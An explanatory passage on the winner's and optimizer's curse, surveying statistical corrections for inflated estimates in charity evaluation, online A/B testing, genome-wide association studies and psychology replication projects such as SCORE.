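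Luke Muehlhauser's essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, published the same year, connected Karnofsky's skepticism with Smith and Winkler's paper and called the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward". Several readers asked where the prior should come from. Karnofsky did not think charity evaluators could usually calculate the adjustment. He preferred an intuitive prior to a formula that leaves out most of what a person knows, and gave more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. In a follow-up, GiveWell suggested setting a minimum for estimated cost-effectiveness and then choosing by the strength of the evidence.

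Christian Smith, who had been the main person responsible for GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analyses, rejected the Bayesian remedy in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). He accepted that it may work well for an organization with many past estimates and precisely measured outcomes, but said that charity evaluators rarely have such data. For them, he argued, the remedy replaces a hard problem with one that is no easier, because "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". He also considered Karnofsky's position inconsistent, since anyone who can draw their prior can calculate with it, and if they can't draw it, there is little reason to call the adjustment Bayesian.

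The objection is strongest for unprecedented projects. Christian Smith puts his own chance of seeing whole-brain emulation (a working computer copy of a brain) at 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and then compromises on 1 in 1,000. No calculation can make such a figure reliable. But he asks for more data than the method needs. Empirical Bayes can estimate the prior from a batch of estimates and the size of their errors, without any measured outcomes. For novel causes, the size of the errors is unknown. Agreement between analysts doesn't reveal it, because two analysts who rely on the same guess will agree closely however wrong the guess is.

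Avoiding a prior is also difficult, because ranking by raw estimates gives the same result as using a flat prior, which is seldom plausible. Christian Smith, who does not recommend ranking by raw estimates either, advises donors to use several models, consult experts and favor projects that show results quickly. A donor can also ask which priors would change the decision. In the example of options A and B, anyone who expects an average value of 5 only needs to judge whether the standard deviation of true values is above or below 3.9.

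In 2026 titotal took a position between the two sides. The simulations show that the correction works perfectly when the analyst knows the spread of true values and errors, but titotal warns that guessing these spreads can introduce new mistakes and possibly make matters worse. Relying on intuition doesn't avoid the problem, because a gut feeling is also a noisy score, and probably a noisier one.

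According to titotal, GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the optimizer's curse and believes that its close scrutiny of top charities already reduces the problem. GiveWell does multiply the estimated benefit of deworming by 0.13, because that estimate rests almost entirely on follow-ups to a single experiment. With a prior mean of zero, this factor would be the right correction if the error were about 2.6 times as large as the spread of true effects. Adding a general correction would partly double-count the same doubt. But titotal is not convinced that scrutinizing each charity separately is enough, since some estimates remain much more uncertain than others even after equal scrutiny.

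GiveWell also runs a fund only for programs backed by many randomized trials, and titotal thinks this avoids most of the problem. If the errors within such a group are about equally large and one prior fits all the programs, shrinking the estimates doesn't change their order. The evaluator then needs a prior only to forecast how much good the chosen program will do.

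## How to correct the winner's score without a prior

A chooser without a credible prior can still find out what the winner is worth by measuring it again. Suppose a company tests 20 designs of a web page on 2,000 visitors each. With every design, 5% of visitors buy something, but the company doesn't know this. The measured rates have a standard error (the standard deviation of their errors) of √(0.05 × 0.95/2,000), or 0.49 percentage points. The highest of 20 normal draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will appear to convert about 5.9% of visitors. If the company shows that design to 2,000 new visitors, the average result is 5%, and the chance of seeing 5.9% or more again is only about 3%.

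The usual 95% confidence interval around the first result misses the true value about 40% of the time. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, and the largest upward error among the 20 exceeds that about 40% of the time.

The second measurement is right on average only if the company uses it alone. Averaging it with the first gives about 5.5%, which keeps half of the overestimate. If the company retests the top five designs and reports the best of the five new results, it has selected again and will report about 5.6%. The retest also needs enough visitors, because a result from 2,000 people is uncertain by about a percentage point either way. Reducing that to 0.4 points takes about 12,000 people.

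### Splitting the data

When new data are unavailable or too slow to collect, an analyst can split the existing data, pick the winner with one part and measure it with the other. The errors in the two parts are independent, so the luck that helped an option win doesn't affect its measurement. However, splitting the data makes the choice worse, because each score rests on less data.

In the earlier example of 100 options, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the option chosen using all the data is worth 1.77 on average. Picking with half the data doubles the error variance and lowers this to 1.45. Picking with 90% of the data lowers it only to 1.73, but an estimate of the winner's value from the remaining tenth has an error with a standard deviation of 3.2, too large for the estimate to be of much use.

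*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) estimates this loss for JOBSTART, a randomized trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 American sites in the 1980s. In simulations based on the trial's results, the true effect on earnings was $514, or more than a quarter, smaller at the site picked with half of the data than at the site picked with all of it.

Cross-fitting uses the data more fully. The analyst picks a winner with one half of the data and measures it with the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two measurements. The two winners may be different options, so the average estimates how well picking with only half the data does on average, rather than the value of any one option. If the company launches the option that wins on all the data, this estimate tends to be too low. In the example of 100 options, it would average 1.45, which is 18%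 below the winner's average true value of 1.77. Splitting the data into ten parts, and each time picking with nine and measuring with the tenth, reduces the shortfall to less than 3%. Double estimators in reinforcement learning use a similar idea.

If all the options are equally good, it doesn't matter which one is chosen, so cross-fitting is right on average. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared several corrections in simulations, some of them calibrated to an online testing platform. Cross-fitting did best when the options were similar, and the uncorrected score did best when they were far apart. In between, methods based on resampling the data often had low errors.

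The best correction also depends on what the estimate is for. Berman and colleagues distinguish the expected disappointment, which is the expected gap between the winning score and the winner's own true value, from the gap between the winning score and the true value of the best option available. With 100 options, the expected disappointment is 1.77, while the gap to the best option's true value averages 1.04.

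### When a test set stops being fresh

The data set aside for measuring gives an unbiased score only until someone uses it to choose. If an analyst dislikes the result and measures another candidate on the same data, the analyst is now using that data to choose, and the score can be inflated again. This is common in machine learning, where developers compare many versions of a model on one test set.

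Suppose 100 versions all answer 80% of questions correctly in the long run, and the test set has 1,000 questions. The standard error is 1.3 points, so if the errors were independent, the best version would score about 83.2%. But every version answers the same questions, so their errors are partly shared. With a correlation of 0.5 between errors, the best version would score about 82.2%. On a new test set, it would score 80% on average. Scores also become inflated, more gradually, when developers use each test result to decide what to try next, even if they never formally pick a winner.

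### Correcting for the fact of having won

An analyst who can't split the data can ask what scores the winner could have had, given that it won. Let U be its score, V its true value, σ the standard deviation of its error and L the runner-up's score. If the errors are normal and independent, U comes from a normal curve around V with everything below L cut off. The chance that an option worth V would score U or more, given that it beat L, is

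q = [1 − Φ((U − V)/σ)] / [1 − Φ((L − V)/σ)],

where Φ is again the share of the standard normal distribution below a point. The analyst knows everything here except V. Solving for the V that makes q equal to 0.5 gives an estimate that is as likely to be too high as too low, and the values that make q equal to 0.025 and 0.975 are the ends of a 95% interval. Geneticists base some of their likelihood corrections on similar cut-off curves.

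The size of the correction depends on how far the winner was ahead. All the figures below are in standard errors.

| Lead over the runner-up | Estimate lies below the score by | Interval reaches below the score by | Interval reaches above the score by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.8 | 36.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| No rival | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

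In a close race, the interval becomes too wide to be useful. A mediocre option that barely won would score just above the cutoff, but so would a terrible option that won. The score therefore can't rule out very low true values. Andrews and colleagues cite a proof by Kivaranovic and Leeb that these intervals are infinitely long on average.

With 20 equally good page designs, the winner leads the runner-up by 0.46 standard errors on average. A winner at 5.9% with that lead gets a corrected estimate of 5.3% and an interval from about 1.9% to 6.8%. If the lead were only 0.1 standard errors, the estimate would be 2.6%, which is absurd when even the worst of the 20 designs typically scores about 4.1%. Besides the winner's score, the calculation uses only the runner-up's, as a cutoff, whereas shrinkage uses all the scores to estimate how well a typical design performs.

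The formula also gives a simple test of whether the winner is worth more than zero. At V = 0, the top and bottom of the fraction are the p-values of the winner and the runner-up, the chances that a worthless option would score as high as each did. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) explains that the winner passes at the 5% level only if its p-value is less than 5% of the runner-up's. A winner with a p-value of 0.001 fails if the runner-up's is 0.01, so the test can miss a good winner when the runner-up is also good.

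### What happened at San Jose

The result at one JOBSTART site, the Center for Employment Training in San Jose, looks like a textbook case of the winner's curse. Participants there earned over $6,500 more than the control group in the third and fourth years, while none of the other 12 sites had a significant effect on earnings. The US Department of Labor then tried to copy the San Jose program at 12 new sites, where participants earned $1,135 less than the control group over the same two years.

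Simulations by Andrews and colleagues confirm that a winner's curse was a serious risk. With realistic differences between sites, the best site's estimate was too high nearly 90% of the time, typically by almost $2,000. But when they applied the correction to the actual results, San Jose's estimate changed by no more than $3, because San Jose was so far ahead. They conclude that selection alone can't explain the failure, and that the new sites probably lacked something San Jose had, such as its close ties to local employers.

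The standard errors are reconstructions, because the original data are no longer accessible. The conclusion would hold unless the true standard errors were at least 1.72 times as large as the reconstructed ones, which would contradict the significance levels in the original report.

Shrinkage with a normal prior would have lowered San Jose's estimate by far more than $3. Andrews and colleagues multiplied the original estimates by slightly more than 0.5 to make the simulated sites differ by a realistic amount. The square of that factor is the average reliability, which was therefore only a little over a quarter. However, thirteen sites are too few to establish such a prior, and the San Jose center had also produced large gains in a separate trial with single mothers. That trial is the closest thing to a retest of the original program, and its results support the smaller correction.

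### Intervals for every option at once

Another approach widens the intervals for all the options enough that they are probably all correct at once, so the winner's interval is probably correct whichever option wins. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the options. With 20 designs, each interval may miss 0.25% of the time, so it extends 3.0 standard errors either way instead of 1.96. The winning design's interval runs from about 4.4% to 7.4%.

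This interval is valid however the errors are related, and it widens only slowly as the number of options grows, extending 3.5 standard errors on each side for 100 options and 4.1 for 1,000. But it is still centered on the inflated score, so it accounts for the uncertainty without giving a better estimate.

Its guarantee is also weaker than the conditional interval's. It is correct in at least 95% of repeated experiments overall, but it may be correct much less often in those where a particular option wins. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a drug trial. A claim about drug A, made because drug A won, needs the conditional guarantee, while the weaker one may be enough for a claim about whichever treatment wins.

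Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid method as the default. It first computes a very wide simultaneous interval, with a 0.5% chance of error, and then does the conditional calculation assuming the true value lies inside that interval. For the 20 page designs, this stops the final interval from going below about 4.1%, however close the runner-up's score is to the winner's.

They also tested these methods on choosing neighborhoods in the 50 largest American commuting zones. The aim was to find neighborhoods where children from poor families earn more as adults than in the places where families with housing vouchers already lived. The gain is measured in percentile points of adult income.

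| Method | Average estimated gain | Average width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 12.25 | 1.13 |
| Hybrid | 10.27 | 3.58 |
| Conditional | 8.19 | 21.46 |

Moving still looks worthwhile after the correction, but with less certainty. In simulations based on the same data, empirical Bayes intervals with a normal prior did badly, with coverage ranging from 1% in some zones to over 80% in others. Coverage was worse on average where the true values were further from normal. This is the best argument for methods that don't need a prior, at least when someone wants an interval as well as a better point estimate.

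### Ignoring the hopeless candidates

The Bonferroni correction widens the winner's interval to account for every option, even those that had no chance of winning. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) proposes a "zoom correction" that allocates nearly all of the permitted error to the options with a real chance of winning. If 3 of 20 options are close together and the other 17 trail by 15 standard errors, the interval extends 2.4 standard errors instead of 3.0. If one option is far ahead of all the others, its interval is nearly the same as the uncorrected one.

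The simpler version of the method needs no assumption about how the errors are related, which matters when every candidate takes the same test. But the lower end of the interval improves on Bonferroni only when some option is far enough behind to stop counting, which takes a gap of four times the Bonferroni margin, or about 12 standard errors with 20 options. The 20 equal page designs would all count, so the correction would gain nothing over Bonferroni.

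Zrnic and Fithian compared the methods on temperature records. Conditional intervals were very wide for the warmest and coldest days of the year, presumably because neighboring days are nearly tied, but they were shorter than the other methods' intervals for the warmest and coldest places on Earth.

The zoom correction can also list the candidates that might truly be the best. On 2024 data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous language models, it listed six models that might have had the highest true win rate, while the Bonferroni method listed nine. One of the six was an old version of GPT-3.5. It probably made the list because it had faced weaker opponents, and a correction for selection can't fix a score that measures the wrong thing.

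### Picking with a little randomness

Bakshi and colleagues get shorter conditional intervals by changing how the chooser picks. Instead of always taking the top scorer, a computer draws the winner at random, with each option's chance proportional to

exp(score / (τ × spread of the scores)).

A small τ makes the top scorer almost certain to win. The benefit comes from knowing exactly how likely each option is to win. Under the usual rule, an option whose score falls just below the runner-up's has no chance of winning, and this sharp cutoff is why the intervals can be arbitrarily long. Under the random rule, its chance only declines as its score falls, so the winning score gives more information about the true value.

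The user sets τ by deciding how much score to give up on average. If the setting used in the simulations were applied to 20 equally good page designs, the top-scoring design would be about four times as likely to win as one scoring 0.46 standard errors lower. The simulations covered four kinds of data and picked three winners at a time. Standard conditional intervals were between 18.5% and 452.5% longer than the new ones, and the random rule gave up much less score than splitting the data in half.

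*Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026) reports a similar benefit in a related problem, where researchers see a result only if it passes a threshold. Randomized methods had the lowest errors when the true effect was near zero.

A manager may find it hard to explain why the company launched the second-best design because of a random number. The guarantee also depends on drawing that number only once. An analyst who redraws until the top scorer wins is simply choosing the top scorer, and the intervals will be too short.

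### Adding up the gains from online experiments

Companies that run websites test thousands of changes, usually by showing the new version to a random half of visitors (an A/B test). They launch the changes with statistically significant gains and often add up those gains to see what a team achieved in a year. The total is too high because it includes only gains that passed the significance threshold.

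Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, developed a correction for this at Airbnb. Suppose a change has a true effect a, its estimate X has a standard error s, and the company launches it if X exceeds b. Counting an unlaunched change as zero, the average overestimate it adds to the total is

s × φ((b − a)/s),

where φ is the height of the bell curve. The total bias is the sum of this over all the experiments, including the failures, because each of them could have been launched by luck. Since a is unknown, the correction puts the estimate X in its place. Mudd and colleagues describe how the method then resamples the data to get an interval.

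Suppose a company runs 100 experiments, each with a standard error of 0.1% of sales, and launches the changes whose estimates exceed 0.196%. If the true effects average zero with a standard deviation of 0.1%, it launches about eight changes, whose estimates add up to 2.16% and whose true effects add up to 1.08%. The correction subtracts 1.21% on average and leaves 0.95%, which is close to the truth. But if none of the 100 changes has any effect, the estimates of the launched changes add up to 0.58% and the correction subtracts 1.08%, so the company would conclude that it had done harm. The correction is too large because it uses the estimate X in place of the true effect a, and so treats noise as real variation between the changes.

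After Airbnb described the method on its blog, *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse” arising from selection*, a reply on a Columbia University statistics blog, recommended the hierarchical approach to shrinkage, a multilevel model, instead. Work at other companies has mostly taken that approach. In *Overcoming the winner’s curse*, a 2024 paper from Amazon, Kessler shows that summing raw estimates can exaggerate what product groups achieve and misdirect resources between them. A Bayesian estimate avoids this if the prior is right, and the later method of Mudd and colleagues depends less on the prior.

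The same bias affects the choice of a launch rule. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) proposes judging a rule by the total gain it would have produced over a company's past experiments, and warns that simple estimates of that total can be badly biased. One remedy is to split each past experiment, apply the rule to one part and add up the gains measured in the other.

A company can also avoid the calculation by keeping a holdout, a random group of users who get none of the launched changes. Comparing them with everyone else retests all the launches together and measures their total effect directly. The drawback, which Datadog emphasizes and which its own statistical alternative avoids, is that some customers go without improvements for months. The winner's curse accounts for only part of the gap between the added-up gains and the holdout result. Eppo, another vendor,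 points out that some changes work only while they are new and that changes can partly cancel each other out.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retest | New data on the winner under the same conditions | Right on average for the chosen option | Someone selects again by the retest |
| Sample splitting | Data that the analyst can divide | Right on average for the option the first part picks | Data are scarce, so both the choice and the measurement suffer |
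| Cross-fitting | Data that the analyst can divide | Right on average for picks made with part of the data | Too low for the full-data winner when more data would improve the choice |
| Conditional interval | Nearly normal errors of known size, and the rivals' scores | 95% coverage for the particular option that won | The race is close |
| Simultaneous interval | A valid interval for each option | At least 95% coverage over all possible winners | Many options make it wide, and its center stays too high |
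| Zoom correction | Limits on how large the errors are likely to be | At least 95% coverage over all possible winners | Few options are far enough behind to ignore |
| Hybrid interval | Nearly normal errors with known variances and correlations | At least 95% coverage over all possible winners | The claim is about one particular winner |
| Randomized picking | Nearly normal scores and a chooser who accepts a random draw | About 95% coverage for the particular option that won | Someone repeats the draw |
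| Lee and Shen's correction | Results of all experiments and a fixed launch rule | A roughly corrected total | Most changes have no effect, or managers ignore the rule |
| Holdout | Users who get none of the changes | Right on average for the total while it runs | The holdout is too small, or effects fade later |

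## How to read a first discovery in genetics and small studies

Researchers choose which discoveries to announce much as companies choose which website changes to launch. They test many possible effects and mostly publish the statistically significant ones. A result usually counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Published effects are too large on average for the same reason that winning scores are, even though many effects can pass this threshold and only one option can have the top score.

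### What a significance threshold does to an estimate

Suppose a study estimates an effect without bias and with normal errors. The estimate is significant at the 5% level if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The study's power is the chance of a significant estimate, given the true effect. The exaggeration ratio is the average absolute value of the significant estimates divided by the absolute value of the true effect. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, also call this the expected Type M (magnitude) error. They pair it with the Type S (sign) error rate, the chance that a significant estimate has the wrong sign.

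If the true effect equals one standard error, the estimate needs an upward error of at least 0.96 standard errors to reach 1.96, the threshold for a significantly positive result. The power is therefore about 17%, the chance of an error that large. (Very rarely, a huge downward error makes the estimate significantly negative.) Every significant estimate is at least 1.96 times as large as the true effect, and these estimates are about 2.5 times as large on average.

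For a true effect of θ standard errors and a threshold of c, the average size of a significant estimate, in standard errors, is

θ + [φ(c − θ) + φ(c + θ) − 2θ(1 − Φ(c + θ))] / power.

φ is again the height of the bell curve, and Φ is the share of it below a point. Dividing the result by θ gives the exaggeration ratio. The formula comes from *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020), which uses it to prove that the ratio always falls as power rises. Earlier researchers had shown this only by simulation.

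| True effect (standard errors) | Power | Exaggeration ratio | Significant estimates with the wrong sign | Significant results whose 95% interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 4.8 | 9% | 60% |
| 1 | 17% | 2.5 | 0.9% | 84% |
| 1.5 | 32% | 1.7 | 0.1% | 92% |
| 2 | 52% | 1.4 | under 0.1% | 95% |
| 2.8 | 80% | 1.1 | under 0.1% | 97% |

The exaggeration is minor at 80% power, the usual standard in public health research. Van Zwet and Cator also prove that when power is below about 50%, the confidence intervals of significant results exclude the true effect too often.

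The exaggeration also causes problems when researchers use a first estimate to plan the next study. Suppose a pilot study has 17% power and reports an effect 2.5 times too large. A researcher who wants 80% power to detect an effect of the reported size will recruit only about a quarter more participants than the pilot had, and the new study will have only 20% power to detect the true effect. It will probably miss the effect, and readers may conclude that the effect does not exist. The new study would need nearly eight times as many participants as the pilot to have 80% power to detect the true effect.

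A stricter significance threshold reduces false discoveries but exaggerates the effects of true ones more. If journals required a significance level of 0.5% instead of 5%, the exaggeration ratio of a study that now has 80% power would rise from 1.12 to 1.29. Van Zwet and Cator warn that such proposals may backfire for this reason.

### From linkage scans to genome-wide studies

Geneticists ran into this problem early because they search the whole genome and need strict thresholds to avoid false alarms. In linkage studies, they look for stretches of chromosome that relatives tend to inherit together with a trait. William Beavis simulated such studies in experimental crosses, so he knew the true effect of every gene. His estimates for correctly detected genes were far too large with 100 offspring, slightly too large with 500, and close to the truth with 1,000. Geneticists call this the Beavis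 effect. *Estimation of genetic variance contributed by a quantitative trait locus* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which Beavis co-wrote, treats it as a typical case of the winner's curse.

Göring, Terwilliger and Blangero (2001), in *Large Upward Bias in Estimation of Locus-Specific Effects from Genomewide Scans*, argued that researchers could not reliably use one data set of the size then realistic both to locate a gene and to estimate its effect. The estimate for a detected gene could be almost unrelated to its true effect. They considered attempts to correct the bias unsatisfactory and recommended using a separate sample to estimate the effect.

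Genome-wide association studies, which later became the standard method, test up to a million or more DNA variants one at a time. The usual threshold is a p-value of 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 5% divided by a million tests. An estimate reaches it when it is 5.45 standard errors from zero. With c = 5.45, the formula above gives the following figures.

| True effect (standard errors) | Chance of passing | Average significant estimate (standard errors) | Exaggeration ratio |
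|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 in a million | 5.66 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 0.03% | 5.71 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 7% | 5.90 | 1.5 |
| 5.45 | 50% | 6.25 | 1.15 |
| 7 | 94% | 7.13 | 1.02 |

The first three rows show Göring and colleagues' point. The true effects differ by a factor of four, but the average significant estimates differ by only 4%, because a weak effect that passes the threshold nearly always passes by a small margin. This happens because the threshold is strict. At the ordinary 5% threshold, an effect of four standard errors would pass 98% of the time, and its significant estimates would be about 1% too large on average.

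If 100 variants each have a true effect of four standard errors, one study will detect about seven of them and overestimate their effects by almost half. A second study of the same size will also detect about seven, but mostly different ones. The two lists will seem to contradict each other, even though every variant on them has a real effect.

*The projack* illustrates the inflation with a study of psoriasis, a skin disease. Researchers compared about 1,350 patients with 1,400 other people and reported ten of the most significant variants out of 480,000. In a replication with 5,000 patients and 5,000 controls, all ten had weaker effects. The strongest effect in the first study shrank comparatively little, as expected from the table for an effect far above the threshold.

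Inflated effects can also bias studies that build on them, in either direction. Mendelian randomization uses genetic variants to test whether one thing causes another, such as whether cholesterol causes heart disease. In its simplest form, it divides a variant's effect on heart disease by its effect on cholesterol. If researchers choose variants for their strong effect on cholesterol and take that effect from the same data, they divide by too large a number and underestimate the harm. If they choose variants by their effect on heart disease, they overestimate the harm. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes both errors and notes that the same inflation can make genetic risk scores less accurate.

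### Correcting an estimate for the threshold

The usual correction in genetics is conditional likelihood. It looks for the true effect that makes the observed estimate most probable, given that the estimate passed the threshold. For an estimate of z standard errors, this is the θ that maximizes

φ(z − θ) / (power at θ).

The numerator is largest when the true effect equals the estimate. Dividing by the power favors smaller effects, because most of their estimates would never have been published. Setting the slope of the expression's logarithm to zero shows that the maximum is at the true effect whose average significant estimate equals the one observed. The table above can therefore be read in reverse to correct an estimate, so 7.13 becomes 7, 6.25 becomes 5.45, and 5.90 becomes 4.

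Near the threshold, though, a small change in the estimate changes the corrected value a lot, as it does in the conditional correction for the winner of a close race. The correction reduces an estimate of 5.90 to 4, 5.66 to 1, and 5.5 to 0.4.

In *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2007), Sebastian Zöllner and Jonathan Pritchard present an algorithm that corrects for the winner's curse in genetic studies that compare patients with healthy people. It estimates how common each genotype is and how likely its carriers are to get the disease, given how common the disease is and that the study detected the variant. The algorithm removed most of the bias even when power was low, but overcorrected slightly.

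In *Bias reduced estimators and confidence intervals for odds ratios*, Zhong and Prentice study two-stage designs, in which researchers test all the variants in some of the participants and only the promising ones in the rest. They show that the bias can be severe and propose several corrections. The best of these was nearly unbiased except at very low power. But at low to moderate power, all the corrected estimates varied more from sample to sample than the uncorrected ones.

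The 2023 review compared several corrections on simulated data and on real data for body mass index, diabetes and height. Conditional likelihood methods, which correct each variant separately, tended to perform poorly. Methods that use all the variants, such as empirical Bayes, generally had smaller errors. Another approach, resampling, repeats sample splitting many times to measure how much the estimates fall. *Resampling methods to reduce the selection bias in genetic effect estimation* reports that three resampling estimators reduced the bias effectively, and recommends one for low power and another for high power.

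### Whether the correction predicts replications

Replications can test these methods on real data, because a correction that works should predict how many discoveries a second sample confirms. Suppose a variant has a true effect of four standard errors and a published estimate of 5.90, and the replication has a quarter as many participants. The standard error doubles, so the true effect is now two standard errors and the published estimate is 2.95. If success means a significant result in the same direction, using a one-sided test at the 5% level, the published estimate implies a 90% chance of success, but the true chance is 64%.

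Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, made this comparison for measurable traits such as height. They found 332 papers that tried to replicate their own discoveries, but only 100 gave enough information to analyze. Those 100 papers tried to replicate 1,652 independent discoveries. The published effects implied that 1,498 would replicate, but only 793 did. A conditional likelihood correction for selection lowered the expected number to 888, so selection accounts for 610 of the 705 missing replications, or 87%.

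The remaining gap of 95 was too large to be due to chance, and Palmer and Pe'er traced it to two causes. Thirteen papers looked for a variant in people of one ancestry and tried to replicate it in people of another. The variant found is often only a marker that people tend to inherit along with the variant that affects the trait, and this link can be weaker in another population. Of the other 87 papers, 48 reported only one sample size for the replication, although some variants had been measured in far fewer people. This made the replications look more powerful than they were.

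The 39 papers with neither problem covered 707 discoveries. The corrected effects predicted 458 successful replications, and there were 457.

Palmer and Pe'er picked this subset themselves, which makes such close agreement suspect, but they checked that random subsets with similar power did not fit as well. When they put the maximum sample sizes back into the calculations for the same 39 papers, the predictions no longer matched the results. The bigger limitation is that two thirds of the original papers reported too little to test. Papers in prestigious journals also tended to replicate better than predicted, possibly because those journals favor papers with successful replications. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate modeling of replication rates in genome-wide association studies*, say that the winner's curse is often not enough to explain failed replications, and their method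 models differences between studies separately.

### Small studies of small effects

A genome-wide study has thousands of participants and a published significance threshold. A small experiment in psychology or medicine usually has much less power, and readers seldom know how many results the researchers discarded. Gelman and Carlin recommend using evidence from outside the study to judge how large the true effect could plausibly be, then calculating what a study with that many participants would be likely to find if the effect were that large.

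Their main example is a claim that attractive parents have more daughters. In a survey of 2,972 Americans, 56% of the first-born children of the most attractive parents were girls, compared with 48% for everyone else. The difference of 8 percentage points had a standard error of 3.3 points and a p-value of 0.015. But most known influences on the sex ratio, such as race or the parents' age, shift it by no more than about 2 points, and attractiveness should matter less than that. If the true difference were 1 point, statistically significant estimates would average eight times the true size and have the wrong sign 19% of the time. If it were 0.3 points, they would average 25 times the true size and have the wrong sign about 40% of the time.

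Using the study's own estimate in a power calculation hides its low power. The survey would have a respectable power of about 68% if the true difference were 8 points, but only 6% if it were 1 point. Gelman and Carlin calculate that a study would need at least a million people to detect a difference of 0.1 points.

They also criticize the belief that a significant result is more impressive when it comes from a study with low power, in the way that winning a race is more impressive with a weight on your back. A small study that finds a significant effect has probably just had a large error.

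The exaggeration ratio cannot correct a published estimate, because calculating it requires assuming the true effect. Dividing the estimate by the ratio only makes that assumption look like a finding. Critics can also make the ratio as large as they like by assuming a small enough effect. Gelman admits in *More on my paper with John Carlin* (2016) that he would not typically use these tools himself, because he does not want to summarize evidence by statistical significance. In *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool* (2025), Lakens was surprised by this, since Gelman's original article with Carlin had recommended them quite forcefully. They are still a useful warning when there is good outside evidence about the size of the effect, as there is for sex ratios.

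Conditional likelihood does not require such an assumption. At the usual 5% threshold, it shrinks an estimate with a p-value of 0.04 to about a quarter of its published size, and one with a p-value of 0.003 to about 83%. These corrections are as unstable near the threshold as those in genetics, but they show why a result that barely passes deserves much less trust than its confidence interval suggests.

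Low power is common even in clinical trials, whose designers usually aim for at least 80%. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates that a significant result from a trial with median power overstates the effect by a factor of 2.9. By the formula above, that implies a power of 13% to 14%. Trials can fall so far short because designers often assume an optimistic effect size when they calculate power. Gelman and Carlin point out that researchers who must show adequate power have a strong motive to assume a large effect.

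### What large replication projects found

Several projects, including the Open Science Collaboration's in 2015, have repeated many published studies in the social and behavioral sciences. About half of their high-powered replications confirmed the original finding, and the effects were on average about half as large as first reported. One project, which Grens describes in *Latest Effort to Replicate Psych Studies Yields 62 Percent Success*, repeated 21 psychology studies from *Nature* and *Science*. It confirmed 62% of them, and even among those the effects were smaller on average. False positives cannot explain that decline, and selection probably makes it look smaller than it is, because a replication is more likely to succeed when its own error inflates the effect.

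The largest recent results come from SCORE, a program funded by the American defense research agency DARPA. It involved 865 researchers and published its main findings in April 2026, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, by Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, reports the program's replications of 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The teams registered their plans in advance and used larger samples than the original studies, with a median of 545 participants instead of 206.

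About 49% of the papers replicated, meaning the new result was significant and showed the same pattern. For another 10%, the new result was significant but showed a different pattern. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Success rates in the six disciplines ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63% in education, but each discipline had so few papers that these differences could easily be due to chance.

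The share of papers that count as replicated depends on how replication is defined. Across 13 measures, it ranged from 29% to 75%. The highest figure came from pooling the original and new data, which keeps part of the original exaggeration. Many genome-wide studies make the same mistake when they report a combined estimate from the discovery and replication samples.

A replication can fail even when the effect is real, so half of the papers failing does not mean that half of the effects are false. Tyner and colleagues put the median power of the replications at 99.6%, but that is for effects as large as the original ones. A replication with 545 participants has only about 65% power to detect a true correlation of 0.10, so about a third of such replications would fail even if every effect were real and of that size.

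### Telling selection from other causes

Tyner and colleagues list many possible reasons for such shortfalls, including unreported negative results, questionable research practices and overlooked differences between the original study and the replication. They do not estimate how much each contributes.

Publication bias is mostly authors and journals applying the significance threshold to whole studies. Van Zwet and Cator plotted more than a million results from medical papers, measured in standard errors, and found a striking shortage between −2 and 2. They then collected 732 results from the preliminary screening that researchers do before choosing which variables to study further. These results had mostly not yet been selected for significance. They showed no shortage near zero and became steadily rarer the further they were from it.

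Flexible analysis means trying several outcomes, subgroups or statistical models and reporting the one that works. If there is no real effect, five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one significant result. Flexible analysis adds to the exaggeration caused by the significance threshold, so a correction that assumes a single planned test will be too small. Requiring researchers to register their analysis before they see the data prevents this flexibility.

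A rough calculation suggests that the significance threshold alone accounts for about half of the decline in SCORE. With 206 participants and a true correlation of 0.10, the power is about 30%, and significant estimates average 0.18. They are therefore 0.08 too high on average, while the median correlation fell by 0.15. Flexible analysis, changed conditions or both could explain the rest. But the calculation assumes that every paper had the median sample size and the median effect, so it could easily be far off.

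Changes in population and conditions are a weak explanation for most of the decline. If researchers had chosen the original settings without regard to the results, changing the setting should increase an effect about as often as it reduces it. In SCORE, the replication found a smaller effect for 126 of the 157 papers where Tyner and colleagues could compare correlations. But researchers may choose settings where they expect a strong effect, in which case the original estimate may be right for its own setting but too high for others.

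Repeating the study in both the original population and a new one can show whether a smaller effect in the new population comes from an exaggerated first estimate or a difference between the populations. If the effect is smaller in both, the original estimate was probably exaggerated. If it is smaller only in the new population, the populations differ. Several large replications in different places provide a similar test, because selection in the original study cannot make later studies disagree with each other.

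## How to read scores of AI systems picked as the best of many

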